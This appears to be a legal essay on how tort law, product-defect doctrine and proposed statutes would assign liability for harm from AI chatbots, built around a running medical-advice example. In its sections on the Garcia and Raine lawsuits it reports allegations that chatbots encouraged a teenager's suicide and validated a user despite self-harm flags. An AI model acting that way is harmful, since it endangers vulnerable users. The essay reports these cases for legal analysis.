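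Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, would apply to AI the existing rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do. She treats an AI system as a subordinate and holds its "principals" responsible, meaning the people or companies best able to monitor and direct it. At first this would usually be the developer, but responsibility would tend to move to owners and operators as AI became more widespread. If several principals shared control, each would be liable for the whole loss. Employers can sometimes escape liability when an employee was pursuing personal interests, but Lior sees no room for that excuse with AI systems because they have no such interests.

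The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected the employee analogy for English law. Even where courts accepted it, Lior's proposal might not help the two users whom a careful chatbot missed, because a nurse who gave the same sensible advice would have committed no tort for which an employer could be liable. Lior argues more broadly that courts can adapt existing doctrines, so she isn't proposing a general rule that every harmful output leads to payment.

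Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, makes the most far-reaching proposal for physical injuries. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for every such injury that arises from the use of AI systems, including self-driving cars, medical AI and robots, whether or not anyone was at fault. A federal statute modelled on workers' compensation would set fixed benefits, and officials rather than courts would decide claims. In exchange, injured people would lose the right to sue under state tort law.

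Logue sets three conditions for a scheme of this kind. First, the business must be able to reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else and must respond to the incentive to do so. Second, consumers must be largely unresponsive to such incentives, partly because of cognitive biases and partly because their health and disability insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products. Third, the remaining accidents must be independent of one another, so that an insurer can cover them. Losses from bad financial advice don't meet the third condition, because a market crash hits everyone at once and no developer can control it. For financial and legal AI, Logue would therefore rely mainly on duties of care and loyalty, with strict liability only for failures to carry out instructions properly.

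Daniel would probably qualify for compensation, though perhaps not for the full $500,000. His case also shows a weakness in the comparison with workers' compensation. Officials can usually tell whether someone was hurt at work, but it is much harder to tell whether a chatbot harmed a sick person or the illness would have caused the same harm anyway. They would have to decide this for every claimant who had asked for medical advice.

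Geistfeld and Logue also disagree about whether strict liability would benefit the people it protects. Geistfeld points out that many of them already have insurance. Strict liability would make them pay for a second layer of cover through the price of the product, and they would lose out if the extra safety was worth less than the extra cost. In the running example, a developer that asks the question has already taken every precaution worth taking. Its liability payments would compensate injured users without making the product safer, unless the payments led it to offer less medical advice. Logue answers that people's own insurance gives them no reason to choose safer AI products. Who is right depends on how many users lack good cover and how much safer developers would become, and both questions need evidence to settle.

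Erdélyi and Erdélyi would separate compensation from liability. They object that extending strict liability to AI would discourage innovation and avoid the problem of unforeseeable harm rather than solve it. They propose a guarantee fund, at least partly financed by the AI industry, for claims that are impossible or extremely difficult to win in court. Daniel could receive money from such a fund without anyone deciding that the developer owed it to him.

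Zachary Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes strict liability for AI across the board, because an AI-enabled treadmill doesn't pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. He thinks negligence and product law are flexible enough for most cases, with special legislation for potential catastrophes and insurance for harms that involve no tort. He also argues that no current theory of tort law could justify one system for AI and another for everything else. This last objection is serious. If Daniel had telephoned a careful nurse and received the same advice, he would have got nothing, and it is hard to explain why he should get $500,000 because he typed his question instead. Logue can answer this objection because he would apply his three conditions to any product or service that causes physical harm.

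Abraham and Sharkey agree that no single rule will be enough. They expect negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation each to suit some uses of AI or some kinds of harm. But they warn that judges may be reluctant to treat what looks like a single subject in several different ways, because tort law has moved over centuries from a patchwork of rules towards a more uniform standard of care. General-purpose systems make it harder to decide which rule applies. The same chatbot might tell Daniel to rest and, a minute later, advise him to sell his shares. If each type of system had its own rule, it would be unclear which one covered that chatbot, whereas Logue's division by type of harm would put the injury in his compensation scheme and leave the investment loss to ordinary law.

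## How product-defect law moved from results towards reasonableness

Under product-defect law, the middle position between negligence and strict liability, a manufacturer's liability depends on whether its product was as safe as it should have been. If a power tool was that safe and hurt someone anyway, the manufacturer owes nothing.

American judges developed product-defect law in the middle of the twentieth century so that injured people wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But when the complaint was about a product's whole design, judges had to decide how safe the product should have been. That was difficult, and to do it they weighed risks against precautions, much as they do in negligence cases.

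### From an exploding bottle to a general rule

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut through nerves and muscles. She had no evidence of a specific mistake by the company that filled the bottle, but in *Escola v Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944) the Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict in her favour because the jury could infer carelessness from the explosion itself. An engineer had testified that the glassmaker tested about one bottle in 600 at more than nine times the normal pressure, and that its tests were "pretty near" infallible. A new bottle was therefore unlikely to have a hidden flaw, and the court thought careful filling and inspection would ordinarily prevent an explosion.

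Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win, but he wrote a separate concurrence arguing that a manufacturer should pay whenever a defect in its product injured someone, however careful it had been. He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate some dangers and stop others from recurring, while the public can do neither. Like Holmes, he thought a business could spread the cost of injuries across the public. Buyers were also less able to protect themselves than before, since they relied on trademarks and advertising and knew little about how factories worked.

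Traynor added that negligence law was already close to strict liability in these cases. A jury could infer carelessness from an accident and reject the company's evidence of careful work, which the injured person could rarely test. He thought courts that wanted to impose liability without fault should do so openly.

Retailers already had this kind of liability. A retailer that sold a dangerous product had to compensate its customer even if it could not have tested the product, because the law treated the sale as including a promise, or "implied warranty", that the goods were fit for use. The retailer could then recover the money from its supplier. Traynor wanted to let the injured person claim directly from the manufacturer. Geistfeld (2003) explains in a chapter on the case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, that Traynor freed the warranty from the restrictions of contract law by treating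 it as part of tort law.

Traynor called his rule "absolute liability", but he would have limited it to defective products in normal and proper use, and to injuries traceable to the product as it reached the market.

The whole court adopted Traynor's approach nineteen years later, in *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, when a piece of wood flew out of it and struck his forehead. Traynor wrote for the court that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells an article knowing that buyers won't inspect it for defects, and a defect in it injures someone. The purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of these injuries, instead of people who were "powerless to protect themselves". The manufacturer objected that Greenman had waited more than ten months to tell it about the accident, but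 the court held that strict liability didn't depend on the notice rules in sales law.

Greenman might well have won in negligence too. His experts testified that the machine's screws were inadequate, so normal vibration loosened the machine's grip on the wood, and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. The court accepted that a jury could reasonably have found the manufacturer negligent. So the case that established strict product liability already involved a precaution the manufacturer hadn't taken, and the court didn't have to decide what "defect" would mean if nobody could name a better fastening.

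### What an ordinary consumer expects

The American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, lawyers and law professors, publishes summaries of American case law called Restatements. They are guidance for judges and have no legal force of their own, although Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that courts often treat them almost like statutes.

In 1965 the Institute included strict product liability in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. That section makes a commercial seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller took all possible care. Under the consumer-expectations test in the Institute's commentary, a product is "unreasonably dangerous" if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with ordinary knowledge of the product, would expect. The test protects sellers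 of butter, sugar or liquor from claims about well-known health risks.

The definition could also protect a company whose product was obviously dangerous, which California's judges disliked. In 1972 they refused to make injured people prove that a product was "unreasonably dangerous". On the same day they held that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though any buyer could see the hole.

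### Manufacturing defects and design defects

The Supreme Court of California rejected the phrase in *Cronin v J.B.E. Olson Corp* (1972), a case about a bread van. A metal hasp broke during a collision, and the trays it was holding slid forward and pushed the driver through the windscreen. The driver's expert told the jury that the metal was very porous and much weaker than in a sound hasp.

A hasp that breaks because it differs from what the manufacturer intended has a manufacturing defect. A court can find the defect by comparing the broken hasp with a sound one or with the manufacturer's plans, without deciding how strong hasps ought to be or whether the factory inspected them carefully. A careful company that makes one bad bottle in ten thousand still pays for the injury that bottle causes.

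The same comparison is useless for a design defect. If a manufacturer leaves the rear-view mirrors off an earthmoving machine, every machine will match the plans. A court has to compare the machine with one the manufacturer didn't build and decide whether the manufacturer should have built that one instead. Adding mirrors is an easy case because they are cheap and do little harm. Other changes make a product more expensive or less useful, or protect some people while endangering others, so the court has to weigh a change's benefits against its drawbacks before it can call the original design defective.

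### *Barker v Lull* and the use of hindsight

In August 1970, Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader at a building site because the regular operator had called in sick. That operator later said he had stayed away because he was afraid of that day's planned lifts. The ground sloped sharply, and when the load of lumber seemed to tip, Barker's coworkers shouted at him to jump. A falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away.

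His experts said the loader needed stabilising legs, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that belts would have made escape harder, and that stabilising legs would have let the loader do a crane's job, which it was not designed to do. The trial judge told the jury that the design was defective only if it was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the manufacturer.

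In *Barker v Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment and set out two ways to prove a design defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. It is also defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. For this second test, usually called the risk-utility test, a jury can consider:

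- how serious the danger was and how likely it was to cause harm
- whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost
- what disadvantages the safer design would have had for the product and its users.

An association of trial lawyers objected that this weighing "rings of negligence". The court answered that weighing was often unavoidable. For example, moving a car's fuel tank might prevent an explosion in one kind of crash but make other, more common accidents worse, and a jury couldn't judge the tank's position without considering both effects.

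The court also gave two reasons why its test still differed from negligence. Once an injured person had shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer had to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, since it had most of the technical information. And the jury judged the loader with hindsight, so a manufacturer that had taken every reasonable precaution could still lose.

Shifting the burden of proof helps injured people in practice, but it doesn't change what makes a design good or bad. Hindsight could change that, depending on what jurors may use it for. If they may use Barker's injury to decide that the loader was unsafe, they are close to judging it by results alone, whereas they still have to weigh risks against benefits if they may only use better information about how often such loaders tip over.

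### The Wade-Keeton test

Two law professors whom the court cited, John Wade and Page Keeton, gave hindsight a more exact role. Under the Wade-Keeton test, the jury assumes the manufacturer knew everything about the product's dangers that people had learned by the time of the trial. It then decides whether a reasonable manufacturer with that knowledge would have sold the product in that form. Lawyers say the test "imputes" the knowledge to the manufacturer, because the jury assumes it whether or not the manufacturer actually had it.

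The running example shows how this differs from both negligence and strict liability, assuming a court would treat the chatbot as a product. The chatbot doesn't ask its extra question, and ten people who stay at home because of its reply are injured. In one version, doctors already know when the developer releases the chatbot that the symptoms can indicate a dangerous illness. In the other, nobody could have known this until researchers discovered it shortly before the trial.

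| When the danger comes to light | Owed in negligence | Owed under Wade-Keeton | Owed under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| After the injuries but before trial | $0 | $4,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

If the danger was known before release, the Wade-Keeton test and negligence produce the same result. They differ only when the danger was discovered after release, and courts disagree about whether it is fair to judge a manufacturer as if it had known.

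The test also stops short of strict liability. It imputes knowledge that 10 in every 10,000 people with these symptoms have a dangerous illness, but not that Daniel was one of the ten. Even with hindsight about the illness, the Hand formula still doesn't require sending everyone else to a clinic, so the two people the question would have missed receive nothing.

### The reasonable alternative design

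In 1998 the American Law Institute published the product liability part of its Third Restatement of Torts. It kept liability without fault for manufacturing defects. But under section 2(b), a design is generally defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

Limiting the test to foreseeable risks removes the extra knowledge that Wade and Keeton imputed to the manufacturer, so the developer in the second row of the table would owe nothing, as in negligence. The reasonable alternative design also closely resembles an untaken precaution, and the injured person again has to identify it.

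The extent of this change is easy to overlook. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* originally said that strict liability covered design defects as well as manufacturing ones. A correction a week later explained that the 1998 Restatement had moved design defects to a risk-utility approach "more like negligence". The law professor David Owen had already gone further in 1996, calling "strict" product liability a myth in the title of an article that *A World After Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2017) cites.

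In a negligence case, the court still examines the company's conduct, such as whether it skipped tests or ignored warnings, while in a design-defect case it examines the product itself. In practice the evidence often overlaps, because the best way to show that a company designed something carelessly is usually to show what it should have designed instead.

### Do consumer expectations need a separate test?

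James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement, hold that nobody can judge a design without weighing the drawbacks of a safer one. A car could always have thicker steel or a lower top speed. If a court ignores the drawbacks of these changes for drivers, it has no principled way to decide when a car is safe enough.

General Motors made a similar argument in *Soule v General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule broke both ankles when another car struck her Camaro near the left front wheel, which collapsed and crumpled the floor beneath her feet. She blamed a weak weld and the design of the frame, while GM said the collision would have broken her ankles anyway. GM also asked the Supreme Court of California to abolish the consumer-expectations test. It argued that consumers' opinions are unstable and often unreasonable, that most people have little idea how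 safe a complicated product can be, and that a jury looking at one part in one accident may forget that the whole car has to suit every driver.

The court accepted much of this for cases like Soule's. Ordinary drivers have no particular expectation about how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision, so the jury should have used only the risk-utility test. But the mistake hadn't affected the verdict, and Soule kept her award of $1.65 million.

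The court kept the consumer-expectations test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience. One of its examples was a bus passenger who fell from her seat during a sharp turn and complained that there was no grab bar within reach. Photographs of the bus were enough evidence, because jurors knew what it was like to ride one. In such cases, the manufacturer can't defend itself with expert evidence that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, so a product can fail the consumer-expectations test even if it would pass the risk-utility test.

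Douglas Kysar, another law professor, defends consumer expectations as an independent test because ordinary people care about aspects of risk that a comparison of costs and injuries can leave out. For example, they may object more to a danger they didn't choose or couldn't control, even if it injures no more people. This is a reason to take their expectations seriously, but it doesn't help a jury when consumers have no clear expectation.

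The test can also bring the law closer to judging by results. In a 1985 case that the Supreme Court of California discusses, a woman developed toxic shock syndrome from tampons before the public knew about the risk. An appeal court held that she had every right to expect such a seemingly harmless product wouldn't make her seriously ill. That reasoning doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer could have made a safer tampon.

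But consumers' expectations can also favour the manufacturer. The following year, a woman who had believed that her breast implants would last for life without leaking lost on the consumer-expectations test in another California court, after surgeons testified that implants could be expected to fail. If people learn to expect failures, a product can meet their expectations without becoming any safer. Under *Barker*, however, an injured person can use the risk-utility test even when the product was as safe as consumers expected.

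### Pennsylvania's attempt to keep negligence out

Pennsylvania's courts spent more than three decades trying to keep strict liability separate from negligence. As a result, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Paradigm in Pennsylvania*, judges excluded evidence connected with negligence, and juries had no real guidance on what made a product defective.

The effect is visible in a case brought by Terrence and Judith Tincher. In 2007, lightning struck near their home and punctured a flexible steel gas pipe, and the escaping gas fed a fire that burned for over an hour. The Tinchers' experts said that the pipe's wall was a hundredth of an inch thick and that iron pipe, ten times thicker, was far harder to puncture. The manufacturer's experts answered that flexible pipe resists corrosion, copes better with movement in a building and needs fewer joints, where gas can leak. Making it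 thicker would have removed most of its advantages over iron.

The trial judge told the jury to disregard negligence when deciding whether the pipe was defective. He called the manufacturer a "guarantor" of its product's safety, but said it was not an insurer against every injury. When the jurors returned with questions, he repeated his definitions of "defect" and "defective design". They found that the manufacturer had not been negligent but that its pipe was defective, and awarded the Tinchers almost $959,000.

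The two findings could mean that the jurors saw a real difference between a careless manufacturer and a defective product, or that they didn't understand the instructions, since a guarantor and an insurer sound very similar. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of liability lead to different results when juries understand them.

In *Tincher v Omega Flex* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania abandoned the old approach and sent the case back to the trial court. It declined to adopt the Third Restatement and, like California, kept two tests. An injured person can prove a defect by showing that the danger was unknowable and unacceptable to an ordinary consumer. Alternatively, they can meet a test that puts the Hand formula into words, by showing that a reasonable person would think the probability and seriousness of the harm outweighed the burden of taking precautions.

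White and Williams' *Pennsylvania's Supreme Court Clarifies Pennsylvania's Strict Liability Standard* reports that, unlike in *Barker*, the injured person has to prove that the risks outweigh the benefits, although the Pennsylvania court left open how this burden would work in future cases. Pennsylvania therefore gave up one of the two features that California's judges used to distinguish their test from negligence.

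The court recognised how similar the inquiries had become. It said that the product's character and the manufacturer's conduct are "largely inseparable" in design cases (quoted in The Legal Intelligencer, 2015). It added that not every case is typical, which was one reason to keep both tests.

### Choosing a benchmark

The judges in *Barker* considered how a jury might decide whether a design was "defective" if no one defined the term. Jurors might think that anyone injured by the product should win, or that a product built exactly as its designers intended could never be defective. They could reach either conclusion about the same injury, depending on how they thought the product should have performed.

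An outcome-based standard for AI outputs has the same difficulty. Daniel's injury doesn't by itself show what the chatbot should have told him. Suppose the chatbot asks the extra question and still tells two people with the dangerous illness to stay at home. It failed them both by the standard of a perfect adviser, but it may have worked exactly as its developer intended. Users might have expected it to catch every serious illness, or they might have read a warning and expected it to miss some. It did nothing wrong compared with the best alternative in the example.

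The injury is enough to condemn the reply only if the chatbot is compared with a perfect adviser, and no developer could build a chatbot that always met that standard. Choosing the best alternative means weighing drawbacks, as in negligence. Even the consumer-expectations test involves some judgement about reasonableness, since the court in *Soule* protected only consumers' "reasonable, widely accepted minimum expectations". A reviewer who marks down the reply because a competent health adviser would have caught Daniel's illness is comparing the chatbot with a reasonable adviser, even if the reviewer thinks the injury decided the matter.

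## Whether a harmful chatbot answer is a product defect

A court has to decide whether product-defect law covers what a chatbot says before it can compare the chatbot's reply with a competent adviser's. Judges developed that law for physical products such as bottles, loaders and power tools, and some of its tests fit a conversation better than others.

Suppose Daniel is one of the eight people whose illness the extra question would have revealed. He has a strong claim under the risk-utility test, because asking the question would have been a safer design whose benefits clearly outweighed its drawbacks. The consumer-expectations test is harder to apply, because few people have a settled idea of how often a chatbot should catch a rare illness, whereas jurors know what a bus ride should be like. The test for manufacturing defects doesn't help him, since it covers units that differ from what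 the maker intended, and he and Ruth got the same words from the same system. It might help if the chatbot normally asked the question but by chance didn't ask him, which would put him in much the same position as Gladys Escola with her one defective bottle.

All three tests assume that there is a product, and American courts have generally held that information isn't one.

### The mushroom guide

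In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text.

The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not. It feared that people would be reluctant to share their ideas if they had to pay for mistakes even when they were not at fault. The court also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no general duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

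The court left room for exceptions. Earlier decisions had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the court accepted this because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass, but it compared the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce.

Like the guide, a chatbot's medical reply consists of words that Daniel has to decide whether to follow. But he typed in his own symptoms and received advice about his own case, which is closer to reading a position off a chart than to studying a medical textbook. The developer's role also differs from Putnam's, because Putnam distributed a text that other people had written, while the developer trained the system that generated the reply. So even if the reply isn't a product, *Winter* gives the developer a weak defense against a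 negligence claim.

### What the court decided in *Garcia*

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots, called Characters, that play fictional people, celebrities and others. Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the facts as she alleged them.

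Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was still rated for ages twelve and over. He talked mostly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball, and a therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked a Character what she would say if he could come home to her right now. The Character urged him to, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards.

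The defendants, who included Google and the company's two founders, asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a court takes the alleged facts as true and decides only whether they could plausibly support a legal claim. In May 2025 the court let most of the claims continue, including those for product liability, negligence and failure to warn. On negligence, it held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. It dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

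The company argued that its app was a service. Florida follows section 402A of the Second Restatement, which doesn't define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The court therefore looked at how other judges had separated products from ideas. In one case, a mother claimed that a video game inspired a player to stab her son, and she lost because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. In another, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court treated that app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked.

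Garcia objected to what the Characters said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had Characters imitate human habits such as hesitating and pausing to type. The court held that Character.AI was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". It reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

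This distinction works well for age checks, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. It works less well for Daniel, whose complaint could sound like one about content (the chatbot told him to rest) or about design (its developer built it not to ask an extra question), even though the missing question would itself have been words. The court's reasoning about what made the conversations possible doesn't settle the matter either. A model's design makes all of its answers possible, so if that were enough, nothing a chatbot wrote would count as mere ideas.

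No court decided whether the app was defective. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The judge then dismissed the case, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The ruling on products therefore remains one trial judge's view of unproved allegations. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope.

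Character Technologies later filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because of computing and staff costs.

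In early December the company announced the results of its bankruptcy auction. A new company had bid more than $32 million, partly in cash, for the app and the business, and Disney had bid $20 million for a technology licence and certain legal claims. Both sales still needed the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. The company hopes to settle the remaining legal claims against it through the bankruptcy. There may not be enough money to pay people with unresolved claims in full, whichever standard of liability applies.

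### The free-speech objection

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred all of Garcia's claims. The court noted that a chatbot has no constitutional rights, but it let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The Supreme Court had once similarly let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men the law barred it from serving.

The court then declined to hold, at that stage, that the Characters' output was speech. The company had compared the Characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but hadn't explained why words generated by a language model should count as expression. The court drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI tool. Another court, or the same one with more evidence,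 could still have decided that the output was speech.

The objection is strongest against outcome-based liability, which could lead developers to withdraw medical advice that people like Ruth find useful. Ayres and Balkin's argument that AI programs have no liberty to protect doesn't answer this objection, because readers would lose the advice. Developers can avoid liability for carelessness by taking reasonable precautions, so it leaves more room for useful information. Garcia's complaints about age checks and reporting tools also threaten the exchange of ideas less than a claim based on a reply's content would.

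European law separates information from products in a similar way. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on an aching joint for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a severe skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

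But a company can still be liable for information that isn't a product. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false AI search summaries. The result differs from *Winter*, where the publisher was not liable at all, but it needn't conflict with the horseradish case. The law can hold a company responsible for making or publishing a false statement without treating the statement as a defective product.

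### The claims against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their *Raine v OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes claims in strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn. A jury could therefore find ChatGPT defective without finding OpenAI careless, or the reverse.

Besides alleging rushed safety testing, the Raines claim that Adam's death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the result of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and to validate its users, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*. They say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged his conversations for self-harm but that no intervention followed. They also allege that the company could have blocked such conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted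 material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

These allegations are closer to Daniel's case than Garcia's complaint about age checks, because they concern how the system responds to what a user types. The comparison with copyright also helps to establish a reasonable alternative design. If OpenAI already had the technology to stop one kind of conversation, the Raines can argue that it could have stopped another. They would still need to show how much this would have hurt other users, such as people who want to talk about difficult feelings and have nobody else to talk to.

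OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its response, in which the company blames any harm on Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and on "unforeseeable use", among other things. If the company's system did flag his conversations, it will be hard to argue that his use was unforeseeable, since OpenAI had evidently prepared for conversations of that kind.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', and put them on hold until a trial judge could take over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private lawsuits from October, and the organisation behind them expects them to be added to the same proceeding.

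OpenAI has also told a federal court, in three lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice. A court could decide whether OpenAI misled its customers without deciding whether a chatbot's answer is a product.

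### When a safety filter counts against its developer

If a court does treat a chatbot as a product, its developer may face a problem that Geistfeld described in July 2026. He argues that the Third Restatement treats a malfunction, like a manufacturing defect, as a departure from the product's intended design. This makes sense for an airbag, which its manufacturer intends to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If it does so and the passenger is still hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned.

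AI developers usually state the goal of a safety measure as preventing a harm, as in "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended design is then the safe outcome, so any harm the measure was supposed to stop is a departure from the design. The developer is strictly liable for that harm, however carefully it built the measure and even if nobody could have prevented the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because a developer that adds an imperfect filter has to pay for the harms the filter fails to stop.

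In the running example, the extra question is a safety measure that misses two cases of the dangerous illness. If each miss is a malfunction, the developer owes $1 million even though its chatbot asked everything worth asking. A developer that never tried to catch the illness has no safety measure that could malfunction, so it can be liable only if leaving out the question was a design defect.

Geistfeld proposes returning to what he thinks section 402A originally meant. In his account, the section rested on a warranty in tort law rather than contract, and a product broke that warranty when it malfunctioned in a way that frustrated consumers' expectations. A court would ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers expected. Consumers who have been adequately warned don't expect the measure to remove every risk, so an injury alone wouldn't prove a malfunction.

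The following table shows what a developer would owe, assuming that all the injured users stayed at home because of the chatbot's reply.

| What the developer does | Users can prove that omitting the question is a design defect | Users can't prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the question | $4,000,000 | $0 |
| Asks it, and every miss counts as a malfunction | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Asks it and gives an adequate warning, under Geistfeld's test | $0 | $0 |

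The perfection tax is most harmful in the last column. When users can prove the design defect, the developer still saves $3 million by adding the question. When they can't, perhaps because the developer has all the figures, adding the question costs it $1 million more than doing nothing. Under Geistfeld's test, adding the question never leaves the developer worse off.

Geistfeld's argument assumes that a court would describe the developer's intention as preventing every case. But a developer could set a written target of catching eight cases in ten. A chatbot that met that target would have performed as intended, and the two misses wouldn't obviously be departures from the design. However, courts might be suspicious of a target that a company chose with lawsuits in mind, and Geistfeld's test at least requires the company to tell users about the risk.

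The remedy's effect on the two missed users depends on what the warning says. Suppose that before advising anyone to rest, the chatbot warns that about one in 4,900 people who receive this advice has a dangerous illness. The two users then can't say they expected certainty, so they recover nothing, as in negligence. But the warning lets them choose a clinic visit, which a cautious person might reasonably pay for even though it costs more than the average loss it prevents. If the developer had instead advertised that the chatbot catches serious illnesses, without mentioning that it misses some, both users would have a good claim to their $500,000.

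A standard notice that AI can make mistakes shouldn't be enough, because it leaves out how large the risk is and what users could do about it. Users also form expectations from advertising, so a jury might have to decide whether a reasonable person would have believed the warning or the company's reassurances. The eight states are asking a similar question about OpenAI.

Warnings could also excuse developers for injuries they could have avoided. A developer that left out the question could announce that its chatbot catches no cases of the dangerous illness. Its users would then have accurate expectations, but ten of them would still be injured, and eight of those injuries would be avoidable. Those eight users could win only under the risk-utility test, so a court that adopted Geistfeld's test for malfunctions would be wise to keep the risk-utility test for designs, as California did in *Barker*.

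### A proposed federal rule

Congress could pass a law defining AI systems as products. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would do this and let people injured by AI systems sue under federal law. As introduced, the bill would allow claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the system, and sale of a system in a defective or unreasonably dangerous condition. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

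Under the bill, Daniel would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product rather than a service. He would still have to show that the missing question made the chatbot defective. The developer could still argue that the reply was protected speech, because a statute can't override the First Amendment.

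## Whether foresight can be judged fairly after the result is known

If Daniel's negligence claim reached a jury, the jurors would have to estimate how dangerous the chatbot's reply looked before anyone was hurt, knowing that he suffered a permanent injury. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. If the bias is strong enough, a court that means to judge the reply by what was foreseeable at the time may in practice judge it by the result.

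### An experiment with a flood

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The river usually froze in winter, so the bridge didn't need an operator to let boats through. But ice or a drifting barge could lodge under it and cause a flood. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge, but would cost $100,000 a winter. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so under the Hand formula the city should hire an operator if the chance of a flood in any year was above 10%.

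One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. A second group heard almost the same evidence at a trial. By then, the city had decided not to hire an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told this group to estimate the risk from the information available when the city made its decision.

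A third group heard the trial with an added warning. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had happened.

| Group | Participants | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing before any flood | 25 | 6 (24%) |
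| Trial after the flood | 26 | 15 (57.7%) |
| Trial after the flood, with a warning | 25 | 14 (56%) |

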